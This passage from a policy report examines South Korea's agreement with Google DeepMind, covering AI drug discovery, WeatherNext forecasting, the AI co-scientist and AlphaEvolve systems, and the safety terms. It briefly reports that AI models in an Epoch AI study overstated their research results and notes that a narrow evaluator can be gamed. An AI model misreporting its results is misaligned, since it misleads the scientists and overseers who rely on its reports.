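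Some evidence from patients is encouraging. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose over 12 weeks in those on the highest once-daily dose and fell slightly in those on a placebo. The trial was too small and short to establish that the drug works, and results from one drug are not enough to show that AI raises the success rate.

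Other results have been disappointing. 유 wrote in November 2026 that many AI drug companies had passed the preclinical stage and then failed in Phase 1 or 2, but did not give a rate. No one had produced an AI-designed blockbuster drug by then, and Korea's original target of ten by 2035 had very little evidence behind it.

### The separate role of Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet develops drugs with this technology through Isomorphic Labs, a separate company from Google DeepMind. Some Isomorphic scientists helped create AlphaFold 3. Published accounts of the April memorandum do not include Isomorphic, so the memorandum gives Korean researchers no evident right to Isomorphic's tools, data or drug candidates.

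Isomorphic's main tool is IsoDDE, which combines several AI models to predict how drugs bind to proteins and to search hundreds of millions of possible molecules. The company has agreements with the drug makers Eli Lilly, Novartis, and Johnson & Johnson, and is developing its own treatments for cancer and immune diseases. 유 reported good preclinical results, but the company had not started its first human trials as of November, so it can't yet show whether its better predictions lead to better medicines.

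The 5 billion dollars Isomorphic raised that month, about 7 trillion won, is nearly 38 times the ministry's four-year budget for its two main drug projects. A Korean drug company that wanted IsoDDE would presumably have to negotiate with Isomorphic, as the larger companies did. It might also compete with Isomorphic, since cancer is the main field for both Isomorphic and Korean drug developers.

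## What could DeepMind's weather models add to Korean forecasting?

WeatherNext, DeepMind's family of weather models, could give Korea earlier warning of typhoons and better estimates of wind and solar power output. It may help less with the sudden summer downpours that flood Korean cities, because DeepMind has not yet published a test of its newest model on very heavy rain. The Korea Meteorological Administration (KMA), the national weather service, does not need a partnership to use much of this work, and has run DeepMind's GraphCast model since 2024.

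### How a physics-based forecast works

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure only parts of it, so a computer combines their readings with its previous forecast to fill the gaps. Meteorologists call the result an analysis. The computer then divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this calculation thousands of times to produce a forecast for next week.

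Anything smaller than a grid box, such as a single thundercloud, needs an approximate rule. Narrower boxes help, but halving their width quadruples the number of air columns and usually doubles the number of time steps. That takes about eight times as much computation, which is why weather services need supercomputers.

Small errors in the analysis grow from day to day, so forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points and call the set of runs an ensemble. If a typhoon makes landfall near Busan in 30 of 50 runs, forecasters can put the chance of landfall there at about 60%.

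Korea is one of the few countries with its own global weather model. The KMA completed the Korean Integrated Model (KIM) in 2020 and has run it on a grid of boxes 8 km wide since 2025, according to the World Meteorological Organization notice *KMA Expands SWFP-SAO Coverage* (2026).

### From GraphCast to WeatherNext

A learned model forecasts using patterns learned from past weather instead of solving the equations. DeepMind trained GraphCast, its 2023 model, on decades of weather data reconstructed by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, so 40 steps make a ten-day forecast.

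GraphCast gives only one forecast. If a storm could go either of two ways, a model trained to keep its average error small tends to predict a blurred compromise. GraphCast's 2024 successor, GenCast, could produce an ensemble of different forecasts. It started each step from random noise and refined it into plausible weather, much as image generators do, which took several passes through the network. WeatherNext 2, which Google launched in November 2025 (Google's *WeatherNext 2* (2025)), needs only one pass per step.

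*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes how WeatherNext 2 works. The model represents the atmosphere with 84 values, such as temperature and wind at 13 heights, at each of about a million points on a global grid. It transfers these values to a coarser global mesh, where information can travel between distant places, and then converts the result back to the grid.

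At each six-hour step, the model also draws 32 random numbers that slightly change the network's calculations, so each draw produces a different forecast. The same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, which makes neighbouring places change together. If every grid point had its own random numbers, the model might predict a storm in Seoul and clear sky in nearby Incheon for no physical reason. DeepMind also trained four separate copies of the network and took an equal share of the forecasts from each, because the copies disagree most where the training data left the answer uncertain.

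### Scoring a set of forecasts

DeepMind trains and tests these models with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. For a set of forecasts x and an actual outcome y, the score is:

CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

The first part is the average error. The second is half the average difference between forecasts over all pairs, including each forecast paired with itself.

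Suppose 30 mm of rain falls. Two forecasts of 20 mm have an average error of 10 and no spread, so they score 10. Forecasts of 20 and 40 mm have the same average error but get a better score of 5, because their spread correctly showed that the outcome was uncertain. Forecasts of 0 and 60 mm score 15, so a model can't get a good score just by spreading its forecasts widely.

Alet and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 with GenCast on the weather of 2023, using 56 forecasts from each. WeatherNext 2 scored better on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and forecast length, by 6.5% on average. It produced a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, eight times as fast as GenCast.

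GenCast was a strong baseline because it had beaten ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, as Jason Lee (2026) recounts in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*. GraphCast had beaten HRES, ECMWF's single physics-based forecast, on more than 90% of 1,380 measures. Both results come from DeepMind's own papers.

### What WeatherNext 3 changed

Google introduced the current model, WeatherNext 3, on 3 September 2026. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) keeps the basic method but adds satellite images as an input. These are more recent than the newest ECMWF analysis, which is always several hours old. At 11 p.m. in Seoul, for example, the analysis describes the atmosphere at 3 p.m., while the latest satellite image is from 10 p.m. WeatherNext 3 can therefore start a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours.

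DeepMind also trained the new model directly on measurements from weather stations and on rain estimates from satellites. Earlier models had learned only from analyses, so they also learned the errors in those analyses.

WeatherNext 3 improved on WeatherNext 2 by roughly 5% for conditions higher in the atmosphere, which makes a forecast useful about six hours further ahead. Over six weeks in July and August 2026, it beat AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, by about 10% in the first week of each forecast. Six weeks is a short test, but Google also cites live evaluations by the company Brightband in which WeatherNext 3 ranked as the most accurate global model.

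The rain results vary much more. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) reports improvements of up to 60% when measured against a satellite product that DeepMind had also used in training, up to 30% against radar in the United States, and up to 10% against rain gauges. The 10% figure is the most cautious guide to what Korea might gain.

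### How many grid cells cover Korea?

GraphCast and WeatherNext 2 use a grid spacing of 0.25 degrees, so about 160 cells cover South Korea. WeatherNext 3 has a finer grid near the ground, but its finest spacing, 0.05 degrees, applies only to temperature and dew point, a measure of moisture (Google). Rain and surface wind have a spacing of 0.1 degrees.

A damaging summer downpour can be only a few kilometres wide. The last column of the table shows the average rainfall over one grid cell if 100 mm falls on a circle 5 km across and the rest of the cell stays dry.

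| Model | Approximate cell size in Korea | Cells covering South Korea | Average rain in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast and WeatherNext 2 | 22 × 28 km | 160 | 3 mm |
| WeatherNext 3, rain | 9 × 11 km | 1,000 | 20 mm |
| KIM, global version | 8 × 8 km | 1,600 | 31 mm |

Even a perfect forecast on the older grid would therefore show this flood's rainfall as a light shower. WeatherNext 3 has a much finer grid, but its cells are still slightly larger than those of Korea's own global model. The KMA also has regional and local versions of KIM for more detailed forecasts. *Evaluation of KIM-Regional/Local Forecast Model Performance* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assesses these versions.

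### Typhoons

A version of DeepMind's WeatherNext forecasts typhoons well despite its coarse grid. DeepMind trained it on records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on global weather. It predicts a storm's path and strongest winds directly, although its 28 km grid cells are too wide to show the storm's core. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as good as other leading models' two-day forecasts. DeepMind calls it an open research question why the model is this accurate on such a coarse grid.

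An extra day of warning would be valuable in Korea, where ports and schools need time to close. But forecasts of a storm's position three days ahead are still off by around 100 km, so a storm predicted to stay over the Korea Strait could instead make landfall near Busan.

WeatherNext 3 slightly improved forecasts of storm paths and wind speeds further. However, Rasp and colleagues found that its forecasts for the same storm tended to be too similar in strength and size, so an official could underestimate the chance of a much stronger typhoon. They combined storms from all oceans and gave no separate figures for the western Pacific. The KMA would need to check the model's forecasts of past typhoons that approached Korea before relying on the global average.

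### Heavy rain and record-breaking weather

The most relevant evidence on heavy rain comes from the KMA. In *Operational Application and Performance Evaluation of AI-based Weather Prediction Models*, Shin, Choi and Park (2026) report that AI models tend to underestimate the intensity of heavy summer rain. They recommend correcting the AI forecasts afterwards and continuing to improve the physics-based models.

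Their experience was with GraphCast and two models from other companies, so WeatherNext 3 may do better. DeepMind has addressed the problem mainly through the model's new rain data. But Rasp and colleagues tested rain only up to 4 mm in six hours, because heavier rain was too rare to score reliably. They left extreme rain for future work. The KMA's threshold for a heavy rain advisory has long been 60 mm in three hours, which is 30 times the highest rate they tested.

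WeatherNext 3 improved most at predicting whether it would rain at all. Its hourly updates also give two to three more hours of warning for rain, which could help with fast-growing storms. Neither result shows that it can predict how much rain will fall in the hour of heaviest rain.

Learned models also have difficulty with record-breaking weather because they have no past examples of it, while the equations of physics still apply. In a study published in *Science Advances* in May 2026, the physics-based HRES consistently beat GraphCast and two Chinese AI models on record heat, cold and wind, according to Lee.

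DeepMind's published work is only a partial answer. Alet and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 on temperatures and winds so high that they would normally occur in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. It matched GenCast on temperature and beat it on wind. But GenCast is also a learned model, and weather that rare can still appear in the training data. DeepMind has also raised its cyclone ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000 to catch unlikely outcomes, which works only if the model can produce those outcomes. The May study did not settle how WeatherNext 3 would do, so for now Korea has good reason to keep running a physics-based model alongside any learned one.

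### What the KMA already runs

Besides GraphCast, the KMA has run Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet since 2024. Shin and colleagues started these models from three analyses: KIM's, ECMWF's, and one from the Unified Model, which Britain's Met Office developed. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather generally beat the physics-based models when started from the same analysis.

However, the AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast only when they started from ECMWF's analysis rather than KIM's. ECMWF's analysis may simply be more accurate, but Shin and colleagues also suspect that the AI models do worse with a Korean analysis because it differs slightly from the ECMWF data they were trained on.

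The KMA could test this second explanation cheaply by training WeatherNext 2 further on several years of KIM analyses and checking whether its forecasts improve. DeepMind released the model's code and trained weights in August, and anyone may build on them. If the forecasts barely change, Korea mainly needs a better analysis of its own. WeatherNext 3 would not supply one, because it also starts from ECMWF's analysis.

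The KMA is also developing its own AI tools, including NowAlpha and AlphaWeather, which are not DeepMind products despite their names. *Incorporating AI/ML into Weather Forecasting* (Lee and Cho, 2025) presents NowAlpha, which uses the past two hours of radar images to predict the next ones. KMA forecasters began trying it in February 2025. It addresses the local downpours that a global model can easily miss, but it needs regular maintenance. Lee and Cho list an upgrade to the radar's quality control as a source of "model drift", a shift in the model's output caused by a change in its input. AlphaWeather is an AI assistant that finds information and similar past cases for forecasters.

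The Korea Institute of Atmospheric Prediction Systems is also working on rain forecasts. *Development of AI-based precipitation forecasting at KIAPS* (Oh, Na and Park, 2026) describes a planned system with one model for the next few hours, another that corrects longer-range physics-based forecasts, and a hybrid.

### Is the KMA part of the partnership?

No published account of the April memorandum includes the KMA, which is under the climate ministry, not the science ministry. Google DeepMind named no weather service among the possible first partners, even though weather was one of its fields.

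This gap is serious because the KMA has the radar network, the station records and the forecasters who issue Korea's warnings. Google tells WeatherNext users to rely on national weather services for such warnings. In the United States, DeepMind worked directly with the National Hurricane Center, which used its model in 2025 to warn Jamaica that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly. Korean forecasters would need similarly close contact with DeepMind to learn when they can trust the model.

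KAIST could link the KMA to the work with DeepMind. KAIST and the KMA's research institute held their first international workshop on AI foundation models for weather and climate on 9 and 10 November, 주 reported. The KMA also seems to want its own model. 주 (2026) reports in *기상청, ‘3기 수치예보 자문위원회’ 구성…학·연 전문가와 ‘K-기상예측모델’ 논의* that the KMA's advisers discussed a "K-weather prediction model" in August. Neither event shows that the KMA has joined the work with DeepMind.

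The KMA can use WeatherNext 2 without an agreement, and Google offers WeatherNext 3 forecasts through its cloud services. A partnership would therefore have to add something else, such as a version of WeatherNext 3 trained on Korean radar and rain gauges, or help from the people who built it.

### Wind and solar power

In its announcement, Google gave two possible uses for WeatherNext in Korea: predicting the effects of extreme weather and making better use of renewable energy on the power grid. The second may be easier to achieve because it depends on forecasting everyday weather, for which the evidence is stronger.

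A grid operator has to match supply to demand at every moment. If wind or sunlight falls short, another power station must make up the difference. If there is too much, the operator may have to switch turbines off, as has happened on Jeju Island. Small errors in forecast wind speed matter because a turbine's output rises with the cube of the speed until it reaches its maximum. If the wind blows at 9 metres a second instead of the forecast 10, output is about 27% lower than expected.

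For every hour, WeatherNext 3 forecasts wind 100 metres above the ground, near the height of a turbine's hub, as well as cloud cover and sunlight. Suppose a region expects 6 gigawatts of solar power at noon, but 6 of the model's 64 forecasts imply less than 4. The grid operator then faces about a 9% chance of a shortfall of more than 2 gigawatts, and can decide whether keeping a gas plant ready is worth the cost.

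Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3 forecast sunlight and cloud better than ENS. Its scores for wind measured at stations were about 5% better than WeatherNext 2's in the first days of the forecast. But these stations measure wind 10 metres above the ground, and the researchers did not test the forecasts against actual power output. They also withheld one solar variable, clear-sky sunlight, because the model predicted it unusually badly.

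To turn weather forecasts into power forecasts, a Korean project would need output records from individual wind and solar farms. Korea's grid operators and power companies hold much of this data, but Google did not name any of them as a partner.

### The planned earth-science model

K-Moonshot's February strategy has no separate mission for weather, although the September roadmap may have changed this. Weather's link to the program is therefore the planned foundation model of the Earth system, which is meant to combine observations and simulations to learn how the parts of that system affect one another. This is broader than WeatherNext, which forecasts the atmosphere up to 15 days ahead. For example, the planned model might also show how a warm sea affects rainfall on land over a season.

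South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT wants to use Korea's own large AI models as the common base for its scientific models, so Google would most likely advise or supply a model for comparison. WeatherNext 2 would be a useful benchmark because Korean researchers can run it themselves. A new model that forecast the atmosphere less accurately than WeatherNext 2 would need some other clear advantage.

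The ministry must also avoid duplicating the KMA's work. Lee and Cho included a foundation model for weather and climate in the KMA's plan for 2025 to 2027, before K-Moonshot existed. Building two models would split a limited supply of specialists and computing power. A joint model would bring the KMA into the program and give DeepMind a single Korean team to work with.

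## How would DeepMind's AI scientist systems fit Korea's own?

DeepMind's AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve could each do part of what Korea wants its own AI scientist to do. AI co-scientist proposes and ranks hypotheses, while AlphaEvolve improves computer programs whose results another program can score. Neither runs laboratory experiments, but the ministry wants the Korean system to carry out the whole research cycle on its own by 2035. The ministry also wants that system to be among the best in the world, which makes Google a competitor as well as an adviser.

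### How AI co-scientist forms hypotheses

Google presented the system in February 2025 in the paper *Towards an AI co-scientist*. A later revision, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), describes a team of AI agents built on Google's Gemini model. Each agent has its own instructions, and a supervisor agent divides the work among them.

A scientist starts by writing a research goal in ordinary language. The goal can include limits on the experiments, relevant papers and the scientist's own ideas. The agents then do the following, often at the same time:

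1. The generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
2. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It quickly discards the weakest, searches for earlier work on the rest, and can break a hypothesis into its assumptions to check them separately.
3. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps the system remove duplicates.
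4. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each one a rating.
5. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on highly rated ones, for example by combining two or simplifying one. It leaves the originals in place, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
6. The meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

None of this retrains Gemini. If several reviews of possible drugs for a brain disease find that the drug can't pass from the blood into the brain, the meta-review agent's feedback can direct the reflection agent to check for this every time.

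At the end, the scientist receives a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. In a study of leukaemia drugs, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing candidates from the results.

### One round of the tournament

The ranking agent uses Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. The expected chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B depends on the difference between their ratings:

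P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After a match, the winner gains K × (1 − its expected chance of winning), and the loser loses the same number of points. K controls how quickly ratings change. The example below uses 32, a common value in chess.

Suppose the magnet researcher at the Korea Institute of Materials Science asks how to keep a magnet strong without dysprosium. Hypothesis A is to change a minor ingredient, B is to make the metal's grains smaller, and C is to coat the grains with another metal.

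| Match | Winner's expected chance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1200 | 1200 | 1200 |
| A beats B | 50% | 1216 | 1184 | 1200 |
| C beats A | 48% | 1199 | 1184 | 1217 |
| C beats B | 55% | 1199 | 1170 | 1231 |

C gains 17 points for beating A, which had the higher rating, but only 14 for beating B. The evolution agent might now combine C and A into a new hypothesis, D, which would enter at 1200 and have to win its own matches to rise.

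Gemini picks the winner between competing hypotheses, using a simulated debate of several turns for highly rated ones and a single comparison for lower-rated ones. A high rating therefore reflects Gemini's favorable assessment of the arguments. If Gemini has learned something false about magnets, it could write a hypothesis based on that error and then rate it highly.

Searching the literature reduces this problem. Gottweis and colleagues gave the reflection agent ideas that other scientists had already published, which should have scored low for novelty. The agent's average score for these ideas was 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one.

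### How good are the top-ranked ideas?

Across 203 research goals, the Elo ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system spent more time. This shows that the system can produce ideas that Gemini rated higher than the system's earlier ones, but these ratings are not an independent measure of quality.

The researchers also asked human experts to rank answers to 11 biomedical questions from AI co-scientist and three ordinary AI models. The experts ranked the answers from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system had written each one. AI co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so this was a narrow lead on a small test. On scales from 1 to 5, the experts gave AI co-scientist's ideas 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

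By its own ratings, AI co-scientist eventually did much better than the ordinary models, but two of the newer reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using much less computing. Even in early 2025, a better underlying model could provide some of the benefit of a team of agents.

### The laboratory tests

Researchers tested some of the system's hypotheses in three areas of biology. For the first leukaemia test, AI co-scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. Oncologists received its 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and chose five to test on cells.

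| Problem | What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia | 5 drugs | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia drugs without earlier laboratory evidence | 3 drugs | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drug combinations for leukaemia | 7 combinations in two leukaemia cell lines | 2 had a clear added effect in both lines |
| Liver scarring | Drugs for 3 proposed targets, in miniature livers grown from human cells | Drugs for 2 targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells |
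| Spread of DNA between bacteria | The top hypothesis, against an unpublished finding | It matched the finding |

The most original leukaemia candidate was KIRA6. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, a promising result because the same effect in non-leukaemia control cells took 180 nanomolar. Two of the other three leukaemia types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to halve their growth would already harm the control cells. KIRA6 is also a research compound, not an approved medicine, so it lacks the safety record that makes existing drugs quicker to repurpose.

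Binimetinib, an approved skin cancer drug, worked at just 2 nanomolar in some leukaemia cells, but it had shown little benefit in an earlier trial of patients with advanced leukaemia. AI co-scientist suggested giving it to patients earlier in their treatment, which would need a new trial.

The success rates are hard to interpret because oncologists chose which candidates to test, and because many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish. Three successes out of five would therefore be impressive only if oncologists working without the system did worse. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues for a similarly narrow reading, in which the system, guided by experts, produced candidates that had some support from cell experiments.

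### Had scientists already published the answers?

The bacterial test attracted the most attention. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London studies pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. These pieces can make their own protein shell, but to enter a new cell they need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The group had discovered that the pieces use tails from different phages, which lets them reach more species. The group had not yet published this finding when it asked AI co-scientist how the same DNA had ended up in so many species. Two days later, the system had ranked the correct explanation first.

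Critics objected that much of the answer was already public, since Penadés's group had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages. Penadés replied that the parts had appeared separately and that the system had put them together.

This is a reasonable reply, because connecting scattered findings is useful and scientists often fail to do it. But comparing two days of computing with years of research is misleading, because the scientists had already found a productive question to ask and spent much of their time proving the answer.

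The same objection applies to the other tests. Long before AI co-scientist suggested vorinostat, one of the two successful liver drugs, scientists had studied similar drugs as treatments for scarring. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their leukaemia candidates already had supporting evidence. For KIRA6, the system itself noted that others had studied the drug's target in leukaemia, and it rated the idea only moderately new.

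AI co-scientist mostly works from open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind paywalls and has little access to failed experiments. Before paying to test an idea, a Korean laboratory should therefore have a specialist check that it is new.

### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve needs a more precise question. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple program that solves it badly, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The user normally also supplies an evaluator, a second program that scores each solution (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

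AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop. It picks some of the better programs found so far and prompts language models to change them. It runs and scores the new versions, then keeps the best ones that work correctly. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system also keeps some variety among the programs, for instance by developing separate groups of them. Otherwise it could spend all its time on small changes to one mediocre idea.

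Suppose NAIS's program for assigning research jobs to GPUs leaves the chips idle 20% of the time, and NAIS wants a better one. AlphaEvolve writes three new versions and runs each on a simulation of last month's jobs. The first leaves the chips idle 18% of the time, the second 23%, and the third loses some of the jobs. AlphaEvolve keeps the first, probably drops the second, and rejects the third as incorrect. The next round might reduce the idle time to 15%.

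The loop may need thousands of attempts, so a computer has to score them. At one second per score, 10,000 attempts take less than three hours, but they would take 27 years on a single machine if each needed a one-day laboratory experiment.

The score also has to include everything the user cares about. An evaluator that measured only idle time might favour a program that keeps the chips busy with short jobs and never starts a long climate simulation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints in their problems before AlphaEvolve reliably produced valid solutions.

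K-Moonshot could provide suitable problems for AlphaEvolve. For example, the planned virtual fusion reactor could score thousands of AlphaEvolve's programs for controlling a plasma. But a program might score well only because of an error in the simulation, so the fusion institute would still have to test the highest-scoring programs on its real device.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest because AI systems have since solved much harder problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics (Live Science, 2026, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the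 late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

Large teams of agents were not always necessary. In October, OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model mostly received a single prompt for each problem it tried. This suggests Korea should be careful about building its AI scientist around a fixed team of agents, because the next general model may do some of the agents' work by itself.

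AI has done much worse at open-ended research. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models did better but had already been exposed to the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

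Both studies are small and cover only AI research, so they provide little direct evidence about biology or materials. Part of the difference from mathematics is probably that a computer can check a formal proof quickly and reliably. An agent doing open-ended research has to decide which experiments to run and what their results mean, and it gets much less feedback when it is wrong.

For Korea, the most worrying finding is that the models in Epoch AI's study overstated their results. A scientist working with an AI can catch such an error, but a fully autonomous system might store the false result in the national database and base its next hypothesis on it.

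### Korea's AI scientist mission

이데일리 reported that the September plan calls for an AI "research colleague" by 2028. That is two years ahead of the February target for joint work by researchers and AI, though the 2028 goal may be less demanding.

In its February strategy, the science ministry (과학기술정보통신부) plans to connect a self-driving laboratory to a reasoning engine that is trained on scientific papers and proposes the hypotheses. ETRI and KISTI are to build this platform, and NAIS is to run it. The mission also includes a toolkit for scientists to adapt AI models to their own fields.

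The ministry hopes that the system will eventually make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. This is a poor target for 2035, because the prize often comes decades after the discovery. Hassabis and Jumper received theirs unusually quickly, about four years after AlphaFold 2's breakthrough.

Some of the planned agents are meant for much simpler tasks, such as finding suitable grants, suggesting research partners and formatting reports. They could save scientists time well before 2030, though they won't make discoveries. Their mistakes would usually be easy to spot.

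KAIST has a similar project, the AI Meta-Scientist Initiative. It aims for AI that works at the level of a research institute's director, according to KAIST's *Selected for Two InnoCORE Research Initiatives*. This is close to the government's goal for 2035. The two projects could share models and tests, but there is no public account of how they will divide the work.

Searches found no separate budget for the AI scientist mission. It is also unknown whether ETRI and KISTI have a working first version of the platform.

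### Who leads the mission?

Yoo Yong-kyun, the head of NAIS, took over the duties of program director after Lee Minhyung resigned in June. The Asia Business Daily has given two reasons for the resignation, and both may have played a part. In June, it reported that officials had first told Lee he could keep running his company, and he had asked his investors to approve this. He later learned that he would have to choose between the two jobs. In August, the newspaper attributed his departure to controversies over his academic background and career.

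NST advertised the post in August. The Asia Business Daily's *Science Ministry Invites Applications for K-Moonshot AI Scientist Mission PD* lists the director's duties as writing the mission's roadmap, planning its main projects, securing money for missing technologies, and overseeing which projects receive funding. The ministry has ruled out part-time appointments. No successor has been reported, so it is unclear whether Yoo is still doing both jobs.

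The director's term runs until July 2029, past the 2028 goal but short of the 2030 and 2035 targets. The director will also belong to NAIS, which will run the Korean system. If the director has to choose between Google's system and Korea's, outside reviewers should help decide.

### The AI Co-Scientist Challenge

The ministry's AI Co-Scientist Challenge Korea is a competition separate from Google's AI co-scientist system, despite the shared name. Companies, researchers and students from Korea and abroad could enter, with deadlines in January 2026.

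UNIST, one of Korea's science and technology universities, published the rules. In one track, participants used commercial AI to research a topic and wrote a paper on their results. They also had to submit a list of their data and a record of how they used AI, including logs. In the other track, participants built their own research agents. Ten teams were to receive help with the cost of GPUs and commercial AI models.

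The top prize in each track was only 5 million won, but the winner of the agent-building track could also gain access to much larger programs. One offers companies about 500 million won a year for up to five years, which is enough to turn a prototype into a product.

The logs from the research track may be more useful to the ministry than the winning papers, because the logs could show where commercial AI helped Korean scientists, where it misled them, and how much people had to correct it. Searches found no report of the winners or of any study of the logs.

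### A component, a benchmark or a rival?

Besides joint research, Google DeepMind offered the ministry advice "on ways to best integrate the system", which suggests that the company sees AI co-scientist as a possible part of the Korean platform. It did not promise to hand over the software or build a Korean version.

The February strategy allows for this arrangement, since it calls for using private companies' technology and services while Korea develops more advanced technology of its own. AI co-scientist could form hypotheses for a Korean self-driving laboratory to test, and the laboratory could return the results of failed experiments that are missing from published papers. Gottweis and colleagues also want to connect their system to automated laboratories.

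Korea could copy much of the design without Google's help. Gottweis and colleagues published the agents' prompts and an outline of their logic, and they say the system can work with other companies' language models. So ETRI could build a similar set of agents around a Korean model, although a weaker model would probably produce weaker hypotheses.

AlphaEvolve also has open alternatives. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a free system that matched or beat the results Google reported for AlphaEvolve on five of nine test problems. Its developers did not run AlphaEvolve themselves, but Korean researchers still have good reason to try the free system before paying for Google's.

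In the long run, DeepMind's and Korea's systems would compete. The mission's goal, according to its title, is to build one of the best AI scientists in the world, and Korea can't achieve that if the most important part of its system is a Google product that other countries can also use. Korea's planned foundation model for mathematics would also have to compete with the American models that produced the 2026 proofs.

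The most useful role for AI co-scientist in the next few years may be as a benchmark for Korea's own systems. Korean scientists could give AI co-scientist and a Korean system the same research goals, then test the best hypotheses from each without knowing which system wrote them. If 50% of one system's hypotheses were correct and 30% of the other's, researchers would need to test about 90 from each to detect the difference reliably.

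Korea's self-driving laboratories might eventually make it practical to run so many tests. Until then, NAIS could use unpublished discoveries from the 23 government-funded institutes, much as Penadés's group did. The institutes already know the answers, so each comparison would take days and need no new experiments. For a fair test, NAIS would have to choose questions whose answers could not be pieced together from the institutes' earlier papers.

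## What did the two sides agree on AI safety?

The science ministry and Google DeepMind agreed to jointly research safety frameworks and safeguards for AI models, and to discuss testing methods with the Korean AI Safety Institute (AISI). The published accounts include no promise by Google to give the institute access to its models before release. No joint safety research was publicly known by early December 2026.

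### The safety terms

According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry expects joint research on safety frameworks and safeguards, and continuing talks with the AISI on how to build frameworks and test models. A safety framework is a developer's written procedure for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. Safeguards are protections such as training a model to refuse certain requests.

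In the one sentence on safety in its announcement, Google DeepMind said it would collaborate with the AISI "on research and best practices", following commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google did not mention testing. The ministry did, but it described only discussions of how to test a model, not an agreement to provide one for testing.

At the signing, Bae gave a more concrete reason for the safety work, citing Anthropic's model Mythos as a sign of how deeply AI had moved into hacking and security. He said he looked forward to joint research with DeepMind on using AI safely. Anthropic had restricted Mythos that month to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

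Bae's worry applies directly to NAIS, because its shared data platform would be an attractive target for cyberattacks. But he expressed only a hope, and neither side announced a cybersecurity project.

Korea's later agreements with DeepMind's rivals are more specific. In June, the AISI and OpenAI agreed to share evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses of AI, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). They also plan to test models together on the institute's Korean-language data, ZDNet Korea reported. Anthropic agreed the same month to cooperate on evaluating models and autonomous agents (Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*) and to share information about cyber threats.

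### The Korean AI Safety Institute

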